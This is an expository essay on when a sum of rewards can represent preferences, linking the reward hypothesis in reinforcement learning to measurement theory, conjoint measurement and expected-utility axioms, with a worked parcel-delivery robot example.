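# When Adding Up Rewards Represents What People Want

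## Rewards, preferences and what it means to measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. A designer who wants a robot to find its way out of a maze might set the reward at −1 for every second inside, so that the quickest escape earns the highest total. The designer conveys the goal only through these numbers and a rule for adding them up.

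Measurement theory has roots in nineteenth-century physics and a large later literature in psychology and economics. Measurement theorists study when numbers can represent comparisons, such as which of two rods is longer, which of two minerals scratches the other, or whether a person prefers tea to coffee. They also study how much of the arithmetic on those numbers reflects anything about the things being compared. The same questions apply to reward, because a total of rewards is supposed to represent what somebody wants, and it is not obvious when it can.

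### A robot that delivers parcels

Suppose a robot delivers parcels from a depot, one parcel per step. Each step ends in one of four *events*: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, the robot misses the delivery, or the robot injures someone on the pavement. The depot's manager may refuse to weigh an injury against any number of parcels.

A *history* is a finite sequence of events, one per step. "On time, late, missed" is a history of three steps, and the three delivery events allow 27 histories of that length. Other papers often call a history a "trajectory". A *policy* is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as "take the main road unless it is raining".

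A policy rarely settles which history will happen, because traffic and weather have a part in it. Say that the main road gets a parcel there on time with probability 0.8 and ends in a missed delivery with probability 0.2, independently at each step, while the back streets always make the parcel late. Two trips by the main road can then produce four histories:

- on time, on time, with probability 0.64
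- on time, missed, with probability 0.16
- missed, on time, with probability 0.16
- missed, missed, with probability 0.04

A probability distribution over histories is called a *lottery*. Taking the back streets also gives a lottery, which puts all its probability on "late, late". Choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries.

The *reward* is the number given to one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in a history. Here an on-time parcel earns a reward of 3, a late one 1 and a missed one 0. The expected return of the main road over two steps is 0.64 × 6 + 0.32 × 3 + 0.04 × 0 = 4.8. The expected return of the back streets is 2, so a robot that maximizes expected return takes the main road.

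Often the designer wants later rewards to count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step that precedes it:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the history "on time, late, missed" has a return of 3 + 0.9 + 0 = 3.9, and "on time, missed, late" has a return of 3 + 0 + 0.81 = 3.81. Without discounting, both return 4. Discounting makes the order of events matter. It also keeps totals finite when work never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with γ = 0.9.

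This arithmetic doesn't depend on what anyone wants. To show what she wants, the manager has to compare options. Her *preference relation* is the set of all her judgements that one option is at least as good as another, each usually written A ≽ B. She strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent between them if both hold.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward. The claim is attractive but imprecise. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examined it phrase by phrase to work out what conditions would make it true.

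They start by defining a goal as a preference relation on lotteries over finite histories. Each step of a history is a pair of an observation and an action; in the robot example, a single event stands for the pair. The relation is defined without reference to the environment. The manager can rank a year of perfect deliveries above everything else even if no policy could achieve it, and the town's streets then limit which lotteries are available. The preferences may belong to the agent itself or, as with the manager and her robot, to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them.

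Ranking policies by their histories requires one more decision, because a robot may work indefinitely and every history is finite. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its lottery over histories of each length is at least as good as the other's. A policy may therefore be worse in every comparison for the first month and still rank higher. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view of what it is to prefer a policy, though only one among several.

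The "cumulative sum" can refer to several kinds of total. Bowling and colleagues cover them with one formula by letting the discount factor vary from event to event. A factor that is always 1 gives a plain sum, a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor that occasionally drops to 0 divides the task into separate episodes.

A "scalar" reward is a single number. The manager may care about punctuality, wear on the battery and the comfort of pedestrians, but a scalar reward has to combine these into one number at each step, before any adding starts. That number also has to depend only on the latest step, not on the whole record of the past. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*.

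With these terms defined, the hypothesis can be stated mathematically. For every preference relation on lotteries over histories, there are rewards and discount factors whose expected return ranks policies as the preferences do. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a preference relation must meet for such rewards and discount factors to exist, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis. Those conditions are stricter than they first appear.

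Stated this way, the hypothesis is a claim about measurement. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. The number gets its meaning from the preferences it represents, and two designers can write down quite different numbers and mean the same thing. The same is true of measurements in feet and inches.

### Rods

Length is the standard example in measurement theory because everyone knows how it works. Given a collection of straight rods, we can compare two by laying them side by side, flush at one end, and seeing which sticks out at the other. We can also combine two by laying them end to end in a line, which makes a new, longer rod. Neither operation requires numbers.

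Write a ≽ b when rod a is at least as long as rod b, and a ∘ b for the rod they form when joined. What we want is a function φ that gives each rod a number, such that

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a ≽ b, and

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

The first line makes φ a *representation*, meaning that the order of the numbers matches the order of the things. The second makes it additive. A *representation theorem* is a proof that such a function exists whenever the comparisons meet certain conditions, called axioms. Hermann von Helmholtz gave a version for physical quantities in 1887, and Otto Hölder improved on it in 1901.

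Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, set out a modern form of Hölder's axioms. The comparisons must cover every pair of rods and must be transitive, so that if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. Longer parts must make a longer whole. The way three or more rods are grouped when joined must not affect the total length. A joined rod must be longer than each of its parts. No rod may be infinitely longer than another, so enough copies of the shorter rod must always exceed the longer one. Finally, whenever a is longer than b, there must be some rod short enough to join to b without reaching the length of a.

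The last condition, on the supply of rods, is *structural*, meaning that it restricts the theorem to collections with enough rods. The other conditions are *necessary*, because they must hold if additive numbers exist. If evidence shows that a necessary condition fails, then no additive numbers exist. If only the structural condition fails, additive numbers may still exist, but this proof does not apply.

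Breaches do happen, for example when we compare rods by eye. Rod b may look the same length as c, and c the same length as d, while b is visibly longer than d. Numbers that matched these judgements would have to satisfy φ(b) = φ(c) = φ(d) and also φ(b) > φ(d), which is impossible. A better instrument solves this problem for rods, but it is less clear that one exists for preferences.

When the axioms hold, finding the numbers is mostly counting. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe the procedure with a foot rule as the unit. Suppose one copy of a rod *a* covers two foot rules but not three, so its length lies between 2 and 3. If ten copies laid in a line cover 27 foot rules but not 28, the length lies between 2.7 and 2.8. A hundred copies narrow the range further, and the limit of this process is φ(a).

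The choice of a foot rule was arbitrary. A one-inch rule would have multiplied every number by 12, and the new numbers would match the comparisons and the joinings just as well. A *uniqueness theorem* establishes how much freedom there is in assigning the numbers. For length, only the choice of unit is free. Luce and Suppes show why in *Representational Measurement Theory*, using identical weights on a balance. If one weight gets the number f, additivity forces n of them to get nf. If another assignment gives one weight the number g, n of them get ng. The ratio of the two assignments is f/g for any n, so they differ only by a constant multiplier.

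### How free the numbers are

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) made existence and uniqueness the two fundamental problems of measurement. They call a change of the numbers an *admissible transformation* if the new numbers are an equally good representation. The class of admissible transformations is the *scale type*.

The classification of scales by type came out of a debate over whether a sensation such as loudness can be measured, which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science held from 1932 to 1940. One of its 19 members held that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until somebody could say what it meant to add sensations. The psychologist Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the important question is which changes to the numbers leave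 them serving the same purpose, not whether physical addition is possible. Three of his scale types matter for rewards.

On an *ordinal* scale, any strictly increasing transformation is admissible. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which the Mohs scale ranks by a scratch test. The test shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. Squaring the numbers on the scale, which are all positive, therefore loses no information.

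An *interval* scale allows a change of unit and a change of zero, x′ = ax + b, where a > 0. Everyday temperature is an example, since Fahrenheit and Celsius have degrees of different sizes and different zero points.

A *ratio* scale allows a change of unit only, x′ = ax with a positive. Length is one.

An ordinal scale only has to preserve the order of a ranking, as the robot's events show. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a simple recipe for numbering a ranking. Any item can go first and get any positive number, say 1 for a missed delivery. An on-time delivery is better, so it gets a half more, 1.5. A late delivery falls between the two, so it gets their mean, 1.25. The numbers 1.5, 1.25 and 1 match the ranking, but so do 3, 1 and 0, or 10, 9 and 0.

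Scale type depends on the measurement procedure, not just on the attribute. Hardness need not be ordinal, since other hardness tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, allow ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Physicists also get a ratio scale for temperature by measuring it from absolute zero. But nobody can get a stronger scale just by declaring one. Narens and Luce criticise Stevens for assuming that people's direct judgements of loudness yield a ratio scale. They argue that this requires an explicit set of axioms and evidence that the judgements obey them. The same objection applies to a designer who types "3" next to "on time" and assumes that the number means three units of something.

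### Twice as hot

Scale types help separate claims about the world from claims that depend on the choice of notation. A statement about numbers is *meaningful* if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, illustrate the definition with temperature. In Fahrenheit, 80 degrees is twice 40 degrees, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 26.67 and 4.44, and the first is six times the second. "Twice as hot" is therefore not meaningful, because whether it is true depends on the scale used.

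Comparisons between temperature rises hold in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. If the temperature climbs from 40 to 80 degrees Fahrenheit on Monday and from 80 to 100 on Tuesday, Monday's rise is twice as large, 40 degrees against 20. In Celsius the rises are 22.2 and 11.1 degrees, so Monday's is still twice as large. When every reading x becomes ax + b, a difference x − y becomes (ax + b) − (ay + b) = a(x − y). The shift in zero point, b, cancels, and the change of unit, a, multiplies every difference by the same factor.

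A temperature decrease is a difference, and ratios of differences are the same on interval scales such as Fahrenheit and Celsius. If one climate policy achieves a 10% larger temperature decrease than another in Fahrenheit, it also does so in Celsius. This is easy to get wrong, and Roberts and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the comparison could hold in Fahrenheit but not in Celsius.

A statement can be meaningful and still be false. Roberts and colleagues point out that "I weigh a thousand times what I weighed last year" is meaningful because it is false in every unit. It is less settled whether this kind of invariance is always the right test. Narens and Luce thought it was by no means clear when invariance suffices, and people who work with data have long argued over how strictly to apply Stevens's rules.

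In the depot example, the claim that an on-time parcel is "worth three times" a late one has the same form as "twice as hot". Whether it is meaningful depends on how freely the rewards can be changed, which depends on what they represent. If they represent only the manager's ranking of single events, then 10, 9 and 0 work as well as 3, 1 and 0. But the two sets can rank sequences differently when the robot adds the rewards. "On time, missed" beats "late, late" by 3 to 2 under the first set but loses by 10 to 18 under the second. The second set also reverses the choice of road, giving the main road an expected return of 16 and the back streets 18.

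So the rewards have to reflect the manager's preferences over whole histories, and over lotteries on them, not just a ranking of events. An *additive representation* of those preferences gives each history a number that is the sum of the numbers given to its steps, with preferred histories getting higher numbers. We can add the lengths of rods laid end to end because rods pass the tests that justify adding. The steps of a history also follow one another, but they may fail those tests, since the manager may mind a second late parcel far more than the first. Does a given preference relation have an additive representation? If so, which statements about the totals are meaningful?

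## When a ranking of sure outcomes can be written as a sum

Leave traffic and weather aside and suppose that the manager ranks histories that are certain to happen. If they all have the same number of steps, each is a *tuple*, a list with a fixed number of places and one event in each. Write M for a missed delivery, L for a late one and O for one on time, so that LM is the history in which a late parcel comes before a missed one. The manager's ranking of two-step histories has an additive representation if there are numbers v₁ for events at the first step and v₂ for events at the second such that

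xy ≽ zw exactly when v₁(x) + v₂(y) ≥ v₁(z) + v₂(w).

The values may differ between steps, so an on-time parcel could be worth 15 at the first step and 18 at the second. Using the same reward for both steps requires a further condition.

The theory of when such values exist is called *additive conjoint measurement*, because one ranking of combinations yields a measure of both components at once. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, using a mixture of algebra and assumptions about continuity. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey followed in 1964 with a version that used weaker, purely algebraic assumptions. According to Narens and Luce, this theory led to wide acceptance of the view that measurement does not need an operation like laying rods end to end.

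Even when such an operation exists, it may be unsuitable for measuring value. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If value added up whenever goods were pooled, as length does when rods are joined, this person would prefer the six pairs of trousers. Conjoint measurement avoids this problem by giving each component its own scale and comparing only whole combinations.

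### A consistent ranking with no sum

If a sum exists, an event that two histories share at the same step doesn't affect which history is better. For example, LM beats MM exactly when v₁(L) + v₂(M) > v₁(M) + v₂(M). The v₂(M) terms cancel, so if LM beats MM, a late first parcel beats a missed one whenever the second parcel's outcome is the same in both histories. The general condition, *preferential independence*, is that replacing the events two histories share at the same steps with other shared events never changes which history is better.

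Now suppose the manager ranks the nine two-step histories like this, from worst to best:

MM, LM, ML, MO, OM, LL, OL, LO, OO

The ranking is not obviously unreasonable. She likes service to improve by one grade, so she puts ML above LM and LO above OL. But if one parcel will be on time and the other missed, she wants the on-time one first, so she puts OM above MO. The ranking also satisfies independence, because whatever event is fixed at either step, she ranks the other step's events M, L, O from worst to best.

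Still, no sum fits. We can set the value of a missed delivery to zero at both steps, because adding a constant to all the values of one step raises every total equally. Let a and b be the values of L and O at the first step, and c and d their values at the second. The ranking then requires

0 < a < c < d < b < a + c < b + c < a + d < b + d.

The inequality b + c < a + d means that b − a is smaller than d − c. But a < c < d < b, so the interval from c to d lies inside the interval from a to b, and d − c is smaller than b − a. No values of a, b, c and d can therefore satisfy both the inequality and this ordering.

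The same clash is visible without any numbers for the events. If ML is above LM and LO is above OL, add up the two inequalities between totals. A late parcel appears on both sides at both steps and cancels, which leaves MO above OM. The manager has them the other way round. She has breached *double cancellation*, which covers any events x, y, z at the first step and p, q, r at the second:

if xq ≽ yp and yr ≽ zq, then xr ≽ zp.

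Bouyssou and Pirlot have almost the same example, with OM one place higher. It takes very little to repair the manager's ranking. If she swaps MO and OM and leaves everything else alone, then values of 0, 10 and 15 for M, L and O at the first step and 0, 12 and 18 at the second will do:

| History | MM | LM | ML | OM | MO | LL | OL | LO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 28 | 33 |

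### Measuring one parcel against another

A ranking must satisfy double cancellation to be written as a sum. When conditions like it are also sufficient is easier to see with events finer than three grades. Suppose a parcel can be anything from 0 to 60 minutes late, and write (50, 60) for a history in which the first parcel is 50 minutes late and the second is 60.

We start with both parcels 60 minutes late, written (60, 60), and define one unit as the manager's gain when the first parcel's delay falls to 50 minutes. We then ask her what delay for the second parcel would please her exactly as much if the first were still 60 minutes late. Suppose she answers 48. Then (60, 48) ~ (50, 60), where ~ stands for indifference, so cutting the second parcel's delay from 60 to 48 minutes is also worth one unit. Next we ask what delay for the second parcel would be as good as (50, 48) if the first were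 60 minutes late. She answers 34, so the cut from 48 to 34 is worth another unit. Two more questions give 18 and 0, so the second parcel's values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at delays of 60, 48, 34, 18 and 0 minutes.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call such a series of equally spaced levels a *standard sequence*. It plays the same role as copies of a foot rule in measuring length. The second parcel's levels can then be used to measure the first's. If the manager is indifferent between (38, 60) and (50, 48), a first parcel 38 minutes late is worth two units.

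This procedure needs two assumptions. *Solvability* ensures that the questions have answers. Its restricted form requires that if one event at a step would make a history better than some target and another would make it worse, then some event would make it exactly as good. The unrestricted form requires such an event in every case, which is often too strong. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a firm choosing between a software project and an investment in the cocaine market. Unrestricted solvability would require some level of profit at which the firm finds the two equally attractive.

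The *Archimedean condition* requires that any standard sequence staying between two fixed levels have only finitely many members. It corresponds to the rule that no rod is infinitely longer than another.

Independence alone doesn't guarantee that a sum can represent the ranking. By the values found so far, (38, 48) and (50, 34) are both worth three units, so the manager should be indifferent between them, but neither her answers nor independence implies that she is. Double cancellation does imply it. She is indifferent between (38, 60) and (60, 34), because each is as good as (50, 48), and she is indifferent between (60, 48) and (50, 60). Cancelling the shared delays leaves (38, 48) ~ (50, 34). The version of double cancellation that deals only with indifferences is called the *Thomsen condition*.

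Debreu's proof rests on a geometric result that G. Thomsen had proved earlier under stronger assumptions. Suppose we plot the first parcel's delay on one axis and the second's on the other, and draw a curve through each set of histories that the manager finds equally good. An additive representation exists if we can stretch and squeeze each axis separately until all the curves are parallel straight lines.

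Bouyssou and Pirlot state the result for two steps. Suppose that both steps matter to the ranking and that restricted solvability holds at each. Then an additive representation exists if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive and independent, and satisfies the Thomsen and Archimedean conditions. These five conditions are necessary for any additive representation, while solvability is structural, like the supply of short rods. The repaired ranking of nine histories has a sum even though it fails solvability, since no event at the second step makes a history that begins with a miss exactly as good as LM.

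The Archimedean condition is necessary, but no finite set of answers can refute it, because a violation requires an infinite sequence. In practice, the conditions that a manager's answers can refute are transitivity, independence and double cancellation.

The method is hard to use in interviews, and Bouyssou and Pirlot note that analysts seldom use it. People find it harder to say when they are indifferent between two things than to say which they prefer, and an error in one answer affects the later ones. If the manager should have said 46 instead of 48, every later level of the sequence shifts too.

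If a sum of step values represents a ranking of sure histories, so does a product. When the total T represents the ranking, 2 to the power T does too, and it equals the product of 2 raised to each step value. The choice between them matters only when the numbers must do more than rank sure histories, such as give the right expected values for lotteries.

### A third parcel

When three or more steps matter, the theorem does not require the Thomsen condition. Independence, completeness, transitivity, restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition are enough for the ranking to be written as a sum.

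This is because independence is a much stronger condition with three steps than with two. With two steps, histories that share an event can differ only at the other step, so independence restricts only how single events are ranked. With three, it also restricts how pairs of events are ranked. How the manager trades off the first parcel against the second must not depend on the third, and the same holds for the other two pairs.

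Suppose she still puts ML above LM and LO above OL, and add a third parcel with a delay in minutes. Pick a slow arrival s and a quick arrival q for it such that MLq ~ LLs. In other words, getting the third parcel quickly exactly makes up for missing the first one instead of delivering it late. Then:

- In MLq ~ LLs the second parcel is the same on both sides. By independence we can change it to on time, so MOq ~ LOs.
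- Since ML beats LM, MLq beats LMq, and therefore LLs beats LMq. The first parcel is now the same on both sides. Changing it to on time gives OLs above OMq.
- Since LO beats OL, LOs beats OLs.

Together, these show that MOq is as good as LOs, which beats OLs, which beats OMq. The third parcel is the same in MOq and OMq, so MO must beat OM. If there is a third parcel whose delay can balance the first, then a manager who prefers OM to MO must violate independence somewhere.

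This makes a ranking easier to check, because independence is easier to ask about than double cancellation. But the result depends on fine gradations, which the robot's three events don't provide.

### When there are only a few possible events

Without solvability, independence is not enough however many steps there are. Suppose the robot makes five deliveries, each either on time or missed. The manager gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 points to parcels 1 to 5 when they arrive on time and prefers the history with more points. When two histories tie, she ignores the parcels that arrive in both and looks at the rest. She would rather have

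- parcel 4 than parcels 1 and 3
- parcels 2 and 3 than parcels 1 and 4
- parcels 1 and 5 than parcels 3 and 4
- parcels 1, 3 and 4 than parcels 2 and 5.

She settles any other tie in favour of the side with fewer parcels. This gives a complete, transitive and independent ranking of all 32 histories. But in the four preferences above, parcels 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice on the preferred side and twice on the rejected side, and parcels 2 and 5 each appear once on both. Whatever values the parcels have, the two sides have equal totals over the four preferences, so the preferred side can't have the higher value in all four. The points she started with come close to representing her ranking, but no choice of points can break the ties as she does.

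The general condition for finite sets rules out every pattern of this kind. If, at each step, every event occurs as often in one list of m histories as in another, then the histories in one list must not all be at least as good as their partners in the other, with at least one strictly better. People often call this *Scott's condition*, after a 1964 paper by Dana Scott. Fishburn, in *Additive measurement*, credits Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with identifying it in 1959.

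Double cancellation is a case with lists of length three. In the manager's two-step ranking, the lists are ML, LO, OM and LM, OL, MO, and she prefers each item in the first list to the item in the same position in the second. The five deliveries needed lists of length four.

Scott's condition is necessary because the two lists must have equal totals. It is also sufficient. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown step values. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, a finite system of such inequalities either has a solution or lets us derive 0 > 0 by multiplying some of the inequalities by positive numbers and adding them. The coefficients here are whole numbers, so the multipliers can be too. Multiplying an inequality by three means putting the same pair of histories on the lists three times. So if no sum represents the ranking, some pair of balanced lists violates the condition.

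No fixed list length is enough to detect every ranking that cannot be written as a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that for every m there is a ranking of some finite set that passes the test for lists of length m and fails it for m + 1. But for a set of a given size, a limited number of tests is enough. A computer can also skip the lists and use linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear inequalities, which efficiently determines whether suitable values exist and finds some if they do. Ten deliveries with three possible events each give 59,049 histories but only 30 unknown values. If no sum fits the manager's judgements, the analyst can look for the values that violate the fewest of them or ask her to reconsider some.

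### One reward for every step

In reinforcement learning, only the discount factor may change an event's value from one step to the next. The repaired two-step ranking happens to meet this condition, because its second-step values of 12 and 18 are 1.2 times the first-step values of 10 and 15. The same rewards can therefore be used at both steps with a discount factor of 1.2, which makes later parcels count for more. A factor below 1 is impossible here, since the manager prefers ML to LM.

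Tjalling Koopmans, an economist, gave axioms in 1960 for a single reward with constant discounting. He considered streams of consumption without end, where we can think of deliveries that go on forever. His mathematics had gaps, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, closed. In their version, events vary continuously, as delays in minutes do, and the ranking covers at least all the endless histories that eventually settle on one event forever. Besides being complete and transitive, it has to meet these conditions:

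- *Sensitivity*: the first event makes a difference to at least one comparison.
- *Continuity*: small changes to the events of a history that eventually settles down don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- *Initial-tradeoff independence*: if two histories differ only in their first two events, the comparison doesn't depend on what follows.
- *Stationarity*: if two histories begin with the same event, dropping it and moving everything else forward one step leaves the comparison as it was.
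- *Constant-equivalence*: every history is exactly as good as some history that repeats one event forever.
- *Tail robustness*: if a history is better than repeating some event β forever, it remains better when β replaces everything after a late enough step, and likewise for "worse".

Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that a ranking meets these conditions if and only if it follows the discounted sum u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …. Here u is a continuous reward that is not the same for every event, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

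The proof relies mainly on stationarity. Initial-tradeoff independence only concerns steps 1 and 2, but stationarity extends it to steps 2 and 3, then to steps 3 and 4, and so on, by putting a common event in front. Stationarity also makes the ranking of everything from step 2 onwards independent of what happened at step 1. An earlier theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman shows that overlapping independence conditions like these together imply independence for every set of steps. As with three parcels, the ranking can then be written as a sum with a separate value function for each step: V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + … .

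Suppose two histories begin with the same event. That event cancels, so the ranking of their continuations depends only on V₂ and the functions after it. By stationarity, the ranking must stay the same if the common event is dropped and the continuations start at step 1, where it depends on V₁ and the functions after it. So V₂, V₃, V₄, … and V₁, V₂, V₃, … are two sets of step values for the same ranking. Once every function assigns zero to the same event, two such sets can differ only by a common multiplier, γ. Then V₂ = γV₁, V₃ = γV₂ and so on, and V₁ is the reward u.

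It remains to show that γ is below 1. Let R be the value of repeating an event forever, starting now. This is the event's reward today, u, plus the value of the same repetition starting one step later, so R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be zero for every event, and the first step would never matter. For any other γ, R = u/(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, then 1 − γ is negative, so an event with a higher reward becomes worse when it is repeated forever. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to preferring cake to bread for any finite number of days but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. Tail robustness rules out this reversal. Nothing rules out a γ above 1 when the number of steps is fixed, which is why the two-step ranking could have a factor of 1.2.

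Koopmans's own version ranked every conceivable endless history, which causes a problem if rewards have no upper limit. If γ is 0.9, for example, we can then choose events whose rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so that each adds more than 1 and the total is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that Koopmans's other assumptions rule out such histories, so his axioms implicitly require rewards to be bounded. They instead allow rankings that leave these histories out. They use constant-equivalence and tail robustness to pick out the histories with finite totals, because a condition that mentioned the totals directly would assume the rewards that the theorem is meant to derive. A robot with a finite list of events doesn't have this problem, since its rewards have a highest value.

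A ranking can be written as a sum and still fail stationarity. Suppose on-time, late and missed parcels are worth 3, 1 and 0 as before, but the manager multiplies the values by 1 at the first step, 0.3 at the second and 0.2 at the third. She prefers LMM to MOM, by 1 to 0.9. If we put a missed delivery at the front of both sequences and drop the final miss from both, she prefers MMO to MLM, by 0.6 to 0.3. She would take a late parcel now over an on-time one a step later, but she would rather wait for the on-time parcel if both were a step further off. Her ranking is additive by construction, but no constant discount factor reproduces it. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard stationarity as the most critical of the conditions empirically, and economists have built other discounting models in response to violations of it.

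### Spacing, habit and completion

A simple taste for variety can violate independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a diner who prefers pizza to steak but doesn't want the same meal twice. The diner would rather have pizza today and steak tomorrow than pizza on both days, and would rather have steak today and pizza tomorrow than steak on both days. Which meal is better tomorrow depends on today's meal, so no sum of meal values can represent the diner's preferences.

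The manager may care about variety in a similar way. Suppose she wants to avoid two late parcels in a row and otherwise prefers a run of deliveries to end with an on-time parcel. She then prefers OLO to OOL, but she prefers LOL to LLO because LLO has two late parcels in a row. Whether she prefers the last two parcels to be late then on time, or on time then late, depends on the first parcel.

Habit can reverse it in the opposite direction. Suppose customers get used to the service they had last, so a late parcel disappoints them only if the one before was on time. Suppose also that the manager wants the on-time parcel sooner, other things being equal. OOL and OLO each contain one disappointment, so she prefers OOL. But LOL contains one disappointment and LLO contains none, so she prefers LLO when the first parcel is late.

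Stationarity also fails in both cases, because it requires the ranking of the remaining parcels to be the same whatever the first parcel was. Both managers are consistent, and each has a clear reason for every choice. But that reason concerns how a parcel relates to the one before it, and values assigned to each step separately can't represent that relation.

Independence can fail even more simply when a task is worth nothing until it is complete. Suppose the robot brings a table in two boxes, and one box is useless without the other. The second delivery then matters only if the first succeeded. OO is better than OM because only OO gives the customer a table, but MO is just as bad as MM. To represent this ranking, a sum would need v₂(O) to be both greater than v₂(M) and equal to it, which is impossible.

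Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from a poor description of the options, and that if variety matters, the description should include it. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, make a similar point about an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its user may want the laboratory tidy as soon as possible after nine o'clock, or may not want mail to wait longer than ten minutes. Rewards that depend only on where things are now can't express these preferences. Adding the time of day and how long the mail has waited to the robot's state makes a sum possible again, but the model then has more states and is clumsier.

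The reply is good, but it changes what is being measured. If "late after late" counts as a separate event with a low value, a sum can fit the preferences of the manager who wants late parcels kept apart. But "late after late" can't follow an on-time parcel, so some combinations of events are impossible. The theorems for finely graded events assume that every combination is available for comparison, and Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that results without this assumption are hard to obtain. This difficulty doesn't arise with finitely many histories, because Scott's condition applies to any finite collection of tuples, even if some combinations are missing.

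## When preferences over gambles can be written as a sum

Once traffic and weather are back, the manager has to rank lotteries themselves, because her ranking of sure histories doesn't settle choices between them. Suppose she prefers an on-time parcel to a late one and a late one to a missed one. One road always makes the parcel late, and another gives it an even chance of being on time or missed. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a ranking like hers doesn't determine which road is better, because it doesn't show how much better one event is than the next.

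### One utility for every history

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a ranking of lotteries amounts to maximizing an expected value. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. They gave four axioms, which apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
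- *Independence*: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some probability p.

This independence axiom differs from the preferential independence that sure histories had to satisfy. With sure histories, the shared events happened in the same history as the events that differed, so a dislike of two late parcels in a row could matter. In a gamble, C happens instead of A or B, not alongside them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that a coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it came up heads, the manager gets C whichever gamble she chooses. If it came up tails, she gets A or B, and she prefers A. She therefore seems to have no reason to choose the gamble that contains B.

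Continuity fails for a manager who would accept no chance of an injury, however small, for the sake of a parcel.

A preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if we can assign each history a *utility* u such that the manager prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. The utilities are unique up to a change of unit and zero, so they form an interval scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof.

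The main idea of the proof is substitution. We give the best history under consideration a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any other history is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and its utility is the probability of the best history in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each history in a lottery with its matching gamble. That leaves one gamble between the best and the worst, in which the probability of the best equals the lottery's expected utility, so lotteries with higher expected utility are better.

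These axioms don't relate the utility of a history to its steps. There are 39 histories of one to three deliveries, and each has its own utility. We could still define the reward for a step as the change in utility from adding it to the history so far. These rewards add up correctly, so the reward hypothesis holds trivially, as Bowling and colleagues note. But calculating them may require the full history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires another axiom.

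### Ignoring what has already happened

Write x·A for the lottery A with the event x placed at the front of every history in it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call preferences *memoryless* if

x·A ≽ x·B exactly when A ≽ B.

This is stationarity extended to lotteries. It leads to a formula because expected utilities have so little freedom. For a fixed event x, the numbers u(A) represent the manager's ranking of lotteries. The numbers u(x·A) also represent it, because putting x in front changes no preference. Two expected utilities for the same ranking can differ only in unit and zero, so

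u(x·A) = r(x) + m(x)u(A), with m(x) > 0.

If we set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing happens, to 0, then r(x) is the utility of x alone. Each event x has two numbers, a reward r(x) and a multiplier m(x) on the utility of everything that follows. For three events x, y and z, in that order, the total utility is r(x) + m(x)r(y) + m(x)m(y)r(z).

Suppose on-time, late and missed parcels earn rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and that after a missed delivery the manager cares half as much about the rest of the round. The multiplier is then 0.5 for a miss and 1 for the other events. "On time, on time, missed" has a utility of 2, but "missed, on time, on time" has a utility of 1. The robot needn't remember the miss to act well, since the multiplier scales the utilities of all its remaining options equally. But what each step adds to the total depends on the events before it, so this isn't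 yet a plain sum.

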